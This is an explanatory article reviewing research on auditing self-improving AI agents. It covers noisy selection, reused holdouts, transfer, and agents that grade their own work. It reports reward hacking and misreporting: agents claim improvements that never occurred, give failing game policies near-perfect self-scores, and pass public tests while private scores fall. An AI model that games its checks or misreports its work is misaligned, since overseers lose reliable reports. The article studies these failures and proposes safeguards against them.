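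Sometimes the original run already contains a control. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses at random which of the parent's failures prompts an edit, so the parent's other failures are a comparison group. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* examined 145 such edits. Twelve repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. A test of this size would probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points, so the choice of failure made little or no difference to whether the edit repaired it. The feedback may still have been useful, since an edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures would repair the others just as often.

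Feedback on a specific failure can matter in other settings. In a controlled experiment from the same paper, small models revised their own instructions after seeing either the target failure or a different failure from the same category. Seeing the target failure raised the repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B. The increase for Phi-4-mini was 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Null controls resemble the shadow runs of artificial life, but a shadow run keeps the variation and replaces selection with chance, while a control with useless proposals still selects among them. In the null loop, a shadow that accepted proposals at random would have an average gain of zero, because its final agent would be an ordinary draw and not the luckiest of 100. Subtracting the shadow's score would leave all 7.5 points, which would look like the result of useful selection. Chen and colleagues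 count random acceptance as a null control, so a reader needs to know which kind of control a study used.

### Accepted updates that lower the true score

A score can mislead even when it contains no noise. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop can raise a time-limited score at every step while the true score, the number of tasks the agent would solve with unlimited time, falls at every step.

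Their construction has 2k tasks. The starting agent solves all of them, but each takes slightly longer than the time limit, so its timed score is 0. Each update lets the agent solve one more task within the limit but makes it fail another. After i updates, the agent solves i tasks within the limit, solves 2k − 2i too slowly, and fails i. Its timed score is i and its true score is 2k − i. After k updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to k, but the true score has fallen from 2k to k.

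With k = 3, the agent has six tasks. Suppose the limit is one minute per task and the slow solutions take 70 seconds.

| Updates accepted | Solved within a minute | Solved in 70 seconds | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator measures its own score perfectly and correctly accepts each update as an improvement on that score. The loss can go undetected without anyone trying to deceive the evaluator. Repeating the test would give the same result, and new tasks with the same time limit wouldn't reveal the loss either if the agent made the same trade on them.

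The remedy is to re-evaluate occasionally with a longer time limit. With a limit of two minutes, the four versions in the table score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the decline is obvious. A loop can keep the short limit for routine decisions, as long as the occasional longer test gives the slow solutions enough time to finish. Moser and colleagues do not determine how fast the drift could grow if the improver adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

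The proof shows that such a sequence of updates exists, but it doesn't show that real loops tend to follow one. The same evaluator would also accept an update that made all six solutions faster and broke none. The decline is a loss only if slow answers have some value. For someone who needs an answer within a minute, the starting agent is useless and the timed score is the right measure. The proposition matters when a developer sets a time limit to save money and then treats the score as a measure of ability in general.

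### Edits and repetition in 121 runs

A final score doesn't show how a run reached it, but many loops also save every version they produce. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected such records in a dataset, EvoTrace. It covers 121 runs and 10,672 programs from four systems and five language models. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and covered 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests. In these systems a model rewrites a program for one task, not its own harness, but the cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting is similar to that in self-modifying agents. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun any step from its saved prompt and program.

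A language model labelled each edit with one or more of nine types:

- changing numerical settings
- refining an existing routine
- replacing a core algorithm
- adding a component
- making the code more efficient
- fixing a bug
- removing code
- reorganising code without changing what it does
- adding or dropping an external library

Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an increase were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an external library, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for a new core algorithm. The library figure rests on only 104 edits, and the library label was the only one without good agreement between the model and a human checker. Changes to settings were still over-represented among the edits that set a new best score. Most edits were not part of the chain of versions from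 the starting program to the final best, which had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems.

The runs also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were ones the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five rounds before. In one run, the search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. The MODES metrics would count such a return as change but not as novelty.

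The 30% reported by Pelleriti and colleagues includes lines that differ from deleted ones only in their numbers, and edits that affect only comments or spacing, according to their appendix. The share of exact restorations is therefore lower, although they describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones. The rate of repetition rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Part of that rise is expected because the stock of deleted lines can only grow. Some repetition is also sensible, since programmers restore old lines to undo mistakes.

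In the replay test, the researchers checked whether 36 breakthroughs would happen again by giving a model the saved prompt for each one ten more times. Nearly all the replays produced a working program, but almost none reproduced the original. Their median score was 0.76 times the original's.

A ratio of scores can't establish that the gain is broadly reproducible, which is how Pelleriti and colleagues interpret this result. If the parent program already scored 0.76 of the breakthrough score, a replay at that level has gained nothing. In one of their examples, replays reached 0.96 of the original score in a pattern the researchers label "parent-revert". Selection would also produce a shortfall, because a breakthrough is one of the best draws among many. The winning program may be as good as its score suggests, even if that score overstates what the same prompt usually produces.

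The contest problems allowed an audit because the systems received only public test scores during a run, and the researchers later scored the programs on the private tests that the contest organisers had used. Public and private scores both rose in 9 of 30 cases. In another 9, the public score rose but the private score fell, and in the remaining 12 the private score didn't change. Several of the losses were tiny, but three exceeded 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

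### Claims of improvement in 119 runs

Many agents also run experiments and decide for themselves which changes worked. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents wrote about their experiments with what they actually ran. It analyses 119 existing runs: 91 where agents trained small language models, 20 where they optimised chip designs (Chip-Bench), and 8 where they tried to beat a record for training a small model quickly (the speedrun).

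Their method turns each log into a graph that connects the agent's statements, such as beliefs and predictions, to the actions that tested them. A language model extracts the statements and must quote the log for each one, and ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear there. For questions that need wider context, such as whether an idea is new, the method takes a vote over three answers from the model. Only the result of an action can support or contradict a statement, so confident prose doesn't raise an agent's score. When the researchers scored the same logs again, the median score changed by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.08 with a different judge model.

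Two of the benchmarks had logged the true results of many experiments, 310 in the speedrun and 150 in Chip-Bench. The table gives the share of these experiments that really beat the run's best result so far.

| Agent's verdict on the experiment | Speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% |

In the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were somewhat informative but far too optimistic. Repeating a run with the same configuration shifted the result more than most of the agents' changes did, so an agent that trusted a single result was often responding to noise. In Chip-Bench, experiments that the agent called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those on which it gave no verdict.

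These percentages shouldn't be generalized to all 119 runs, because most had no logged results to check. The standard is also strict, since a change that improves on the version it started from but not on the best so far counts as a false claim.

False improvements also affect what the agent does next. In the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a false improvement. In the null loop, an accepted change does no harm beyond inflating the score, but a real agent may spend the rest of its budget refining a change that never worked.

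### New structure or new numbers

Records can also help distinguish a new algorithm from better settings for an old one. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings. A language model chose which settings to change, a median of six per program. A standard optimisation method then tried 24 combinations, using earlier results to choose later ones.

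Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases the researchers could compare the result with the best score the full run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat that score in 13. On one geometry problem, the full run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and a tuned program from the same run reached 0.886.

The researchers define the tuning gap as the run's best score minus the best score that tuning alone can reach from a given program. A gap of zero or less means that the later rounds scored no higher than tuning alone could. This is a strong result for those 13 programs, and it gives anyone who claims that a long run discovered a new algorithm a baseline that takes little compute. It doesn't show that the whole run was unnecessary, because the search had already produced the structure that they tuned. A large gap wouldn't prove that the structure was new either, since 24 attempts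 might have missed the best settings.

Shi and colleagues found signs that testing new ideas helps. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of experiments but contributed only 10% of the real gain. This is a correlation, and agents already doing well may have had more opportunity to explore. The relationship weakened but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for run length.

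A complete record of the code can show that a component is new to its lineage, and rerunning the program without that component can show whether the score depends on it. It is harder to establish that the component is new in any wider sense. One edit in EvoTrace raised the score on a mathematical problem by 0.991 by introducing JAX and Optax, two existing libraries for numerical computing and optimisation. The edit changed the program's structure, but both libraries had probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Pelleriti and colleagues list recombining ideas a model has already learned as a possible source of gains, but their tests don't isolate it. A record from one task also can't show whether the new structure would help on another.

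The harness's log also limits what can be measured. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on the measure of whether experiments answer questions the agent had written down, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Shi and colleagues attribute such low scores to logs that leave out the model's reasoning, and their method can't distinguish unrecorded reasoning from reasoning that never happened. Their quotation check also assumes that the log is accurate, but an agent that can rewrite its own harness may be able to change the log too.

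## Held-out tests, transfer and repeated use

A log can show what happened during a run, but not how well the resulting agent would do on new tasks. An audit on held-out tasks, which don't influence any choices made in the loop, gives a fair estimate of how much the agent has improved on tasks of that kind.

The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test. A gain on held-out Python bugs is weak evidence of improvement at legal research. The estimate also becomes biased once the loop uses the held-out score to accept or reject changes.

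### How a held-out test wears out

Suppose an agent answers 100 held-out yes/no questions from a stored list of random answers and scores about 50%. The agent never sees the questions, but the loop receives the exact score after each change. The loop flips each answer in turn, keeping the flip if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. The scores contain no noise, so each one reveals a correct answer, which the loop stores. After 100 changes the agent scores 100%, although it would still score about 50% on new questions.

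*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies false promotions, which are accepted changes that don't improve performance on the underlying kind of task. Two causes would exist even if every round used fresh tasks. A loop may pick the candidate that scored highest by luck, and more rounds of testing make it more likely that an unhelpful change will pass by chance. Standard corrections address both by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. But they assume that the candidates were produced without using the test data. A loop breaks this assumption when it adapts its proposals to earlier scores on the same tasks, as in the yes/no example.

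### Limiting what the test reveals

One remedy is to limit the information the loop gets from each use of the test. The reusable holdout, introduced by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2015, does this partly with differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no single test case affects them much. The Ladder, proposed by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt the same year for machine-learning competitions, releases a new score only when a submission is significantly better than the best so far. If the Ladder required an improvement of three points, flipping one answer at a time would reveal nothing, because each flip changes the score by only one point.

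Sun and colleagues designed a stricter method, REUSE, for loops that improve an AI system. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, the researchers draw a fixed set of test tasks that played no part in development.
2. In each round, the loop proposes up to K changes, using separate development data and the outcomes of earlier rounds.
3. REUSE runs the current system and each changed version on every test task, and counts only the tasks that one of them solves and the other fails. A version that is no better should win at most half of these on average. REUSE calculates how likely a fair coin would be to give at least as many wins.
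4. A version passes if this probability is below a threshold. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The loop learns which version REUSE promoted, if any, but no scores.

The promotions themselves still reveal something about the test, so REUSE has to allow for this in the threshold. Let α be the acceptable chance of making any false promotion in the whole run. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison may use up an error budget of

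δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories with p promotions. For any one history, the next candidates don't depend on the test tasks, so the ordinary coin-toss test is valid. REUSE therefore divides the budget among all possible histories. The other terms spread the budget over rounds, promotions and candidates so that the total can't exceed α.

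Suppose α is 5%, K is 8, and half of each budget goes to the coin-toss test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If two versions differ on 100 tasks, the new one must win 67 of them to pass in round 1. By round 10, after two promotions, there are 2,304 possible histories, and a new version must win 80. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require only 59.

With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is then a true improvement on average over tasks of the same kind, however the loop generates its proposals. REUSE also certifies a minimum total gain by adding up the lower bounds. This is an exception to the rule that a test used for selection can't also serve as an audit, but only if the loop receives nothing from the test except the promotion decisions. The guarantee no longer applies if the agent can read the test files or if the tasks were in the model's training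 data.

The method also needs many tasks. If two versions differ on a fifth of the tasks, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect in round 1 is about 3.8 points with 2,000 tasks and about 12 points with 200, according to Sun and colleagues' formula. Later rounds require larger gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, which would be too few to certify most of its steps.

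### What REUSE changed in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that tuned a conventional classifier to predict the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They compared several promotion rules over 30 runs each, and measured true gains on 50,000 further examples that were unavailable to the rules. The table gives selected results for a test set of 2,000 examples.

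| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Share false | True gain (points) | Overstatement of gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 19.2% | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite (population-based search) | 14.3 | 89 | 20.7% | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 17.7% | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| Standard correction for many tests | 1.3 | 0 | 0% | 2.35 | 0.21 |
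| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 0% | 7.02 | 0.05 |

False promotions fell from 20.7% with Elite to zero with REUSE. The standard correction also made no false promotions, but its true gain was a third as large as REUSE's. It isn't clear why REUSE did better. With eight candidates per round, REUSE's threshold is stricter than the standard correction's once it has promoted one change, so a looser threshold can't explain its later promotions. Different candidates may have reached the test under the two rules. With 10,000 examples, the gap in true gain almost disappeared (7.19 points against 6.90).

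In this experiment, simply promoting the best candidate in each round produced a final system as good as REUSE's, even though almost a fifth of those promotions were false. The reused test overstated the total gain of about seven points by less than half a point. REUSE is more useful to someone who needs to know which individual changes helped, or who can't accept a change that makes the system worse. The experiment also differs greatly from an agent rewriting its own harness, where a bad edit can affect every later edit.

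Reuse often seems to cause less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this on ImageNet, a long-used image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The theory has to cover every possible use of the feedback, including flipping one answer at a time, which people who build image classifiers don't usually do.

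This is a good reason not to discard a benchmark after a few uses, but it is less reassuring about agents, which can try thousands of changes and write code that handles particular tasks. In EvoTrace, coding systems raised the public score in 30 cases, and the private score fell in 9 of them. The harm from reuse therefore has to be measured for each kind of loop.

### How far gains carry over

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark show whether a loop has overfitted to the tasks it used, while tasks from other benchmarks show whether it has overfitted to the benchmark's format, tools or grading. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured both in *RRSI*. Their loop used 120 legal tasks to revise the harness around Claude Opus 4.8. They then ran the final harness, unchanged, on 40 new legal tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work.

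One version of the loop was unregularised, so it could accept any edit that raised the score. The other, RRSI, allowed fewer edits per proposal as the run went on and rejected edits that mentioned specific tasks or answers. It also required larger gains from edits that used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and marked unproductive components for removal.

| Harness | Legal tasks used by the loop | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
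|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unregularised | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unregularised harness scored 92.8 in evolution and 40.3 on the other benchmarks, but the gap mostly reflects the benchmarks' difficulty, so gains are a better comparison. The unregularised harness gained 3.4 points on the tasks the loop used, 2.0 on new legal tasks and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1, 2.3 and 3.9 respectively. Choosing between the two by development score would have meant picking the one that transferred worse. RRSI's larger gain on the other benchmarks may partly reflect the greater room for improvement there, but the unregularised harness had the same room and barely improved.

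A larger development gain doesn't guarantee more transfer in coding either. When Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 14.1 points on the first but only 2.2 on the second.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a more encouraging case. The earlier system based each edit on one failed task, while this one can also compare an agent's behaviour on two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its score on a 60-task sample of Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The final agent solved 93.3% of the full 225-task benchmark, most of which the loop had never used, so the improvement extended beyond the sample.

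Without further changes, the same agent scored higher on two other coding benchmarks, gaining 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro (from 16.7% to 26.7%) and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual (from 41.7% to 55.0%). An agent from a rival system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, had gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but it lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Each of these transfer tests had only 60 tasks, so the Mendel Gödel Machine's gains were six and eight more solved tasks. Chance could account for some of that, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few independent runs. Many of the edits also led the agent to read tests and interfaces closely and match them exactly. This is useful in programming, but especially on benchmarks scored by running tests, as all three of these are.

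### Transfer over the course of a run

A single comparison at the end of a run can hide a change in how well gains carry over. The ECG-RSI system trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It updates the model's weights by training on added questions that target the model's errors. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's errors on the 3,000 questions used for feedback and its average score on seven external benchmarks.

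| Round | Error rate on feedback questions | Fall in error rate (points) | Gain on external benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.63% | – | – |
| 1 | 32.77% | 6.86 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.77% | 6.00 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.33% | 5.44 | 0.38 |

The feedback errors fell almost as much in the third round as in the first, but the external gains nearly stopped, and four of the seven external scores fell. The third round's external gain is much smaller than the standard deviation of 1.40 points that the researchers report for the first round's score. Judged only by the feedback errors, the third round would look like steady progress.

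*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a similar trend in systems that make code faster or improve algorithms. Agents could consult a public set of evaluations, while the researchers held back a more realistic set. The share of optimisations that improved the public score but not the realistic one was 73.8% on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithms. Overall, this share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking agents to criticise their own changes reduced the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench.

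The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, which is broader than what metric gaming usually means. Its definition includes changes that exploit a flaw in the evaluation, changes that the loop kept because of a lucky measurement, and changes that happen to suit only the public cases. The percentages are good evidence that public scores were unreliable, but they don't show how often an agent found a loophole. Telling these cases apart would require repeating the measurements and inspecting the code.

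Gains sometimes keep transferring over repeated iterations. *The Trinity* (2026) reports that a self-improving multimodal agent gained 9.4 points on 28 training benchmarks and 6.4 points on 16 unseen ones over the three iterations after its first, so the gain on unseen benchmarks was about two thirds as large. Researchers can tell whether gains keep transferring only by auditing several versions along the way.

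### When deployment changes the world

Even a fresh test on another benchmark usually assumes that the environment doesn't react to the agent. Suppose an updated routing agent finds a shortcut that saves each delivery van 10 minutes in a simulation based on last month's traffic. If the company deploys the update to a thousand vans, they jam the shortcut and each journey takes 5 minutes longer than before, even though the simulation may have represented last month's traffic accurately.

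Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call the missing property Improvement Fidelity. An evaluator has it to the extent that the updates it rates as improvements are still improvements, in the same order of merit, after deployment. They compare two differences:

Evaluator's gain = V(new) − V(old)

Deployment gain = J(new, in the world with new) − J(old, in the world with old)

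V is the evaluator's score and J is the agent's real value. In the routing example, the evaluator's gain is 10 minutes and the deployment gain is −5 minutes. The reversal rate is the share of updates with a positive evaluator's gain whose deployment gain is negative.

An evaluator can be very accurate overall and still fail, because only the updates that the loop proposes matter here. Suppose it scores 100 versions of an agent perfectly, except that it swaps two neighbours in the ranking. Its average error is only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the loop's only proposal is to replace the better of those two versions with the worse one, the evaluator approves it, and the reversal rate is 100%.

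Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested the idea in simulated games and driving. They examined 90 decisions about which update to adopt in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, and two simplified forms of poker. In 51 of those decisions, none of the evaluator's top-rated updates was among the best after deployment. In another poker experiment, the reversal rate was 2.5% when the other players adapted for one step and 51.7% when they adapted for eight. A short trial could therefore have missed most of the reversals.

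Testing every update under realistic conditions is demanding, so the researchers also propose PIVOT-KG, which devotes limited resources to the tests most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0435 when tests were spread evenly and 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG. The method also helped in one form of poker but made little difference in the other, and the main result in Melting Pot was inconclusive.

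These results come from settings designed to react, so they don't indicate how often coding agents would have reversals. A benchmark repository doesn't respond to a patch, but human reviewers might, for example by checking each patch less carefully if an agent starts sending them ten times as many.

### The same budget spent on plain search

A gain can be real, carry over to new tasks and persist in deployment without showing that self-modification was worth the effort. A simpler method might have done as well if given the same large amount of computing. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a budget-matched comparator, which measures the gain available from the same resources without recursion. Examples are sampling many answers and keeping the best, running a fixed improver for the same number of proposals, and searching more widely from the starting agent.

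The first budget to match is the computing an agent uses on each task. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, and a checker always recognises a correct answer. With two independent attempts at each task, the same agent would solve 51% of them (1 − 0.7²). Real checkers make mistakes and attempts tend to fail in the same ways, so the actual rise would be smaller. Still, the unregularised harness in the RRSI study used 2.4 times as many tokens per attempt as the starting one, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from evolution came from extra computing at test time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had also learned to make several attempts at a task, so a fair comparison would let the starting agent do the same.

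The second is the cost of the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine spent $22,000 on SWE-bench. For the same money, a plain search could make many independent edits to the starting agent, keep the best one and test it on held-out tasks. The held-out test is as necessary for plain search as for the self-modification loop, because both select among noisy scores.

Studies often match budgets between two self-improving systems instead. The Mendel and Huxley-Gödel Machines each used 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, with similar token costs per operation. This is good evidence that the Mendel system used its budget better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine did, but it doesn't show that either would beat 24 independent edits to the starting agent. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* include runs in which a fixed base agent makes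 every modification at a matched budget, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine does not. Such runs test whether changing the agent that makes the edits helps, but they still build on earlier edits, so they aren't plain search either.

ECG-RSI comes closer to separating these contributions. Starting from the same model, Wang, Chen and colleagues added 10,000 training questions chosen in four ways. Ordinary questions raised the external score by 0.93 points, and simple synthetic questions raised it by 1.05. A fixed mixture that also included questions about altered heart recordings raised it by 2.34, and choosing the mixture according to the model's errors raised it by 3.01. The fixed mixture therefore achieved more than three quarters of the full method's gain without feedback about errors.

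Even the remaining 0.67 points may overstate what the feedback contributed. The 3.01-point result matches the second round of the main run, in which the researchers trained three candidate models and kept the best. If the other methods trained only one model each, the feedback-guided method had three chances to do well, and matching the number of training questions did not equalize the budgets.

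## When agents write their own tests and judge their own work

An audit needs someone outside the loop to design and run it. Many self-modifying agents instead write their own tests or judge their own results, partly because nobody has time to write a new specification after every edit. Such an agent can raise its score by getting better, but also by writing easier tests or tests that share the mistakes in its code. It may do this without trying to mislead anyone.

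### A policy and its tests, edited together

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's score on its own tests can depart from its real results. Each run began with a weak program for playing an Atari game (the policy) and a few tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current code and the results of its own tests, then submitted a new policy and new tests. The tests gave the policy a self-score between 0 and 1.

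The researchers also ran each final policy through 30 complete games and never showed the agent the results. These games included disturbances the agent didn't know about, such as the console sometimes repeating the previous move. The table gives the average game score for three of the five games, with the self-score in brackets.

| Model | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 148.0 | −20.7 |
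| Human | 30.5 | 1,668.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 (0.94) | 310.0 (0.96) | −21.0 (0.91) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 (0.91) | 282.3 (0.86) | −16.2 (0.90) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 (0.77) | 136.8 (0.92) | −21.0 (0.83) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 (1.00) | 69.8 (0.92) | −21.0 (0.96) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.95) | −21.0 (0.92) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 (1.00) | 270.0 (0.96) | −21.0 (0.96) |
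| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 271.8 (1.00) | −21.0 (1.00) |

GPT-5.5 gave its Breakout policy a perfect score of 1.00, but the policy earned 7.4 points, about a quarter of the human score. It also gave its Pong policy 1.00, though that policy lost every point. Across all seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 policies did worse than random play.

Some of this gap may come from the hidden disturbances, since an agent can't test for a problem it has never encountered. Scoring the same policies without the disturbances would show how much. But the disturbance in Pong, where the console sometimes repeats a move, probably doesn't fully explain why six of the seven models lost every point.

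Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never found a useful policy from agents that found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so it did not reflect the losses or the recovery.

### Why self-scores rise when ability does not

Self-written tests are often too few and too easy. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated customer, builds an agent for a task such as checking invoices or rebooking flights, and writes a benchmark to improve that agent. The researchers then score the finished agent on held-out cases.

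The benchmarks that the models wrote had a median of 7.5 cases. In 86 of 132 builds the agent reached a near-perfect score on them, and in 26 it did so at the first evaluation, which left almost nothing to improve. The small number of cases explains part of this. An agent that handles 80% of all cases has a 17% chance of getting all eight right in a random sample of eight (0.8⁸).

When a self-written benchmark left room for improvement, it exaggerated the gain. Srivastava and colleagues followed 24 optimisation steps in 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8. The self-grade rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, and the held-out score rose by 3.2. In the invoice task, the self-grade rose by 54.9 points and the held-out score didn't change. These averages leave out eight other builds that had already reached the maximum self-grade, so self-written benchmarks were even less useful across the whole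 set. Switching the optimisation stage on or off had no detectable effect on the held-out results of the three models the researchers compared, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

More test cases won't help if the agent can't observe the outcome that matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a web page to increase sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated sign-ups from four properties of the page: a clear call to action, its size, the length of its text and the number of steps in the form. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them.

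In one run, for example, the agent removed steps from the sign-up form and rewrote a dull headline over three cycles, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial, all standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91.

Park and Choi compared three ways to decide which changes to keep. Each figure below is an average over three runs of six cycles, and every run started at about 33 sign-ups.

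| Who decides | Changes kept that did not help | Best result reached | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the page and the change | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row is zero by construction, because that gate keeps a change only if sign-ups rise. In the middle row, the judge had the full text of the page, the exact edit, its own past decisions and an instruction to reject by default. It still kept many harmful changes, but it also rejected 38% of the real improvements, so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. Nothing it read showed how the simulated users would respond, which was the information it needed.

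It is not very surprising that the agent always expected its changes to help, since it had to submit an improvement every cycle and had little reason to submit a change it expected to fail. The 56% also depends on the simulator, whose designers decided how much each property matters. Park and Choi claim only that the gap exists, not that it is the same size elsewhere. They ran the experiment because of what happened on a real web service, where a loop judged its own work for six weeks. The loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

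An outside measurement can be wrong too. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, so the change scored as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, which was the right decision for a business that needs to contact its customers.

Training an agent on its own judgements can further widen the gap between its judged and actual performance. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy against the hidden solutions stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and judges from other model families also accepted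 many of them.

A control run supports this explanation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate barely moved.

The gap between judged and actual accuracy can be no larger than the model's error rate. A judge that accepted every answer would overstate accuracy by 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but by only 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points. The larger gap seen without reasoning is therefore a concern for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which a self-improving agent is supposed to master.

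### A sealed accept-or-reject gate

Guo and colleagues tried to stop bad changes without asking the agent to judge itself better. In their method, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), the agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide which version survives. The harness plays the current policy and the proposed one on a fixed set of hidden game instances. These are separate from the 30 games that measure the final result. If the current policy scores b and the proposed one scores c, SEAL accepts the proposal when

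c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|)

The allowance δ prevents small random differences from blocking a change. Suppose ρ is 10%, δ_min is 0.5 and the current policy scores 14. The allowance is then 1.4, and a proposal must score at least 12.6. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its proposal. After a rejection, both the policy and the tests return to their previous versions.

The rule compares each proposal only with the current policy, so small losses can accumulate. In this example, ten successive proposals that each scored 10% less than the last would all pass, and the score would fall from 14 to 4.9. Also comparing each proposal with the best version accepted so far would prevent this.

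The researchers compared SEAL with no protection and with four other arrangements:

- Stricter tests: the agent may change its tests only to make them stronger.
- Trivial baseline: the policy must beat a very simple one on the agent's tests.
- Own-test gate: the agent's tests decide whether to accept a proposal, and the loop returns to the previous version after a rejection.
- Scores revealed: this works like SEAL, but the agent also learns the hidden test's scores.

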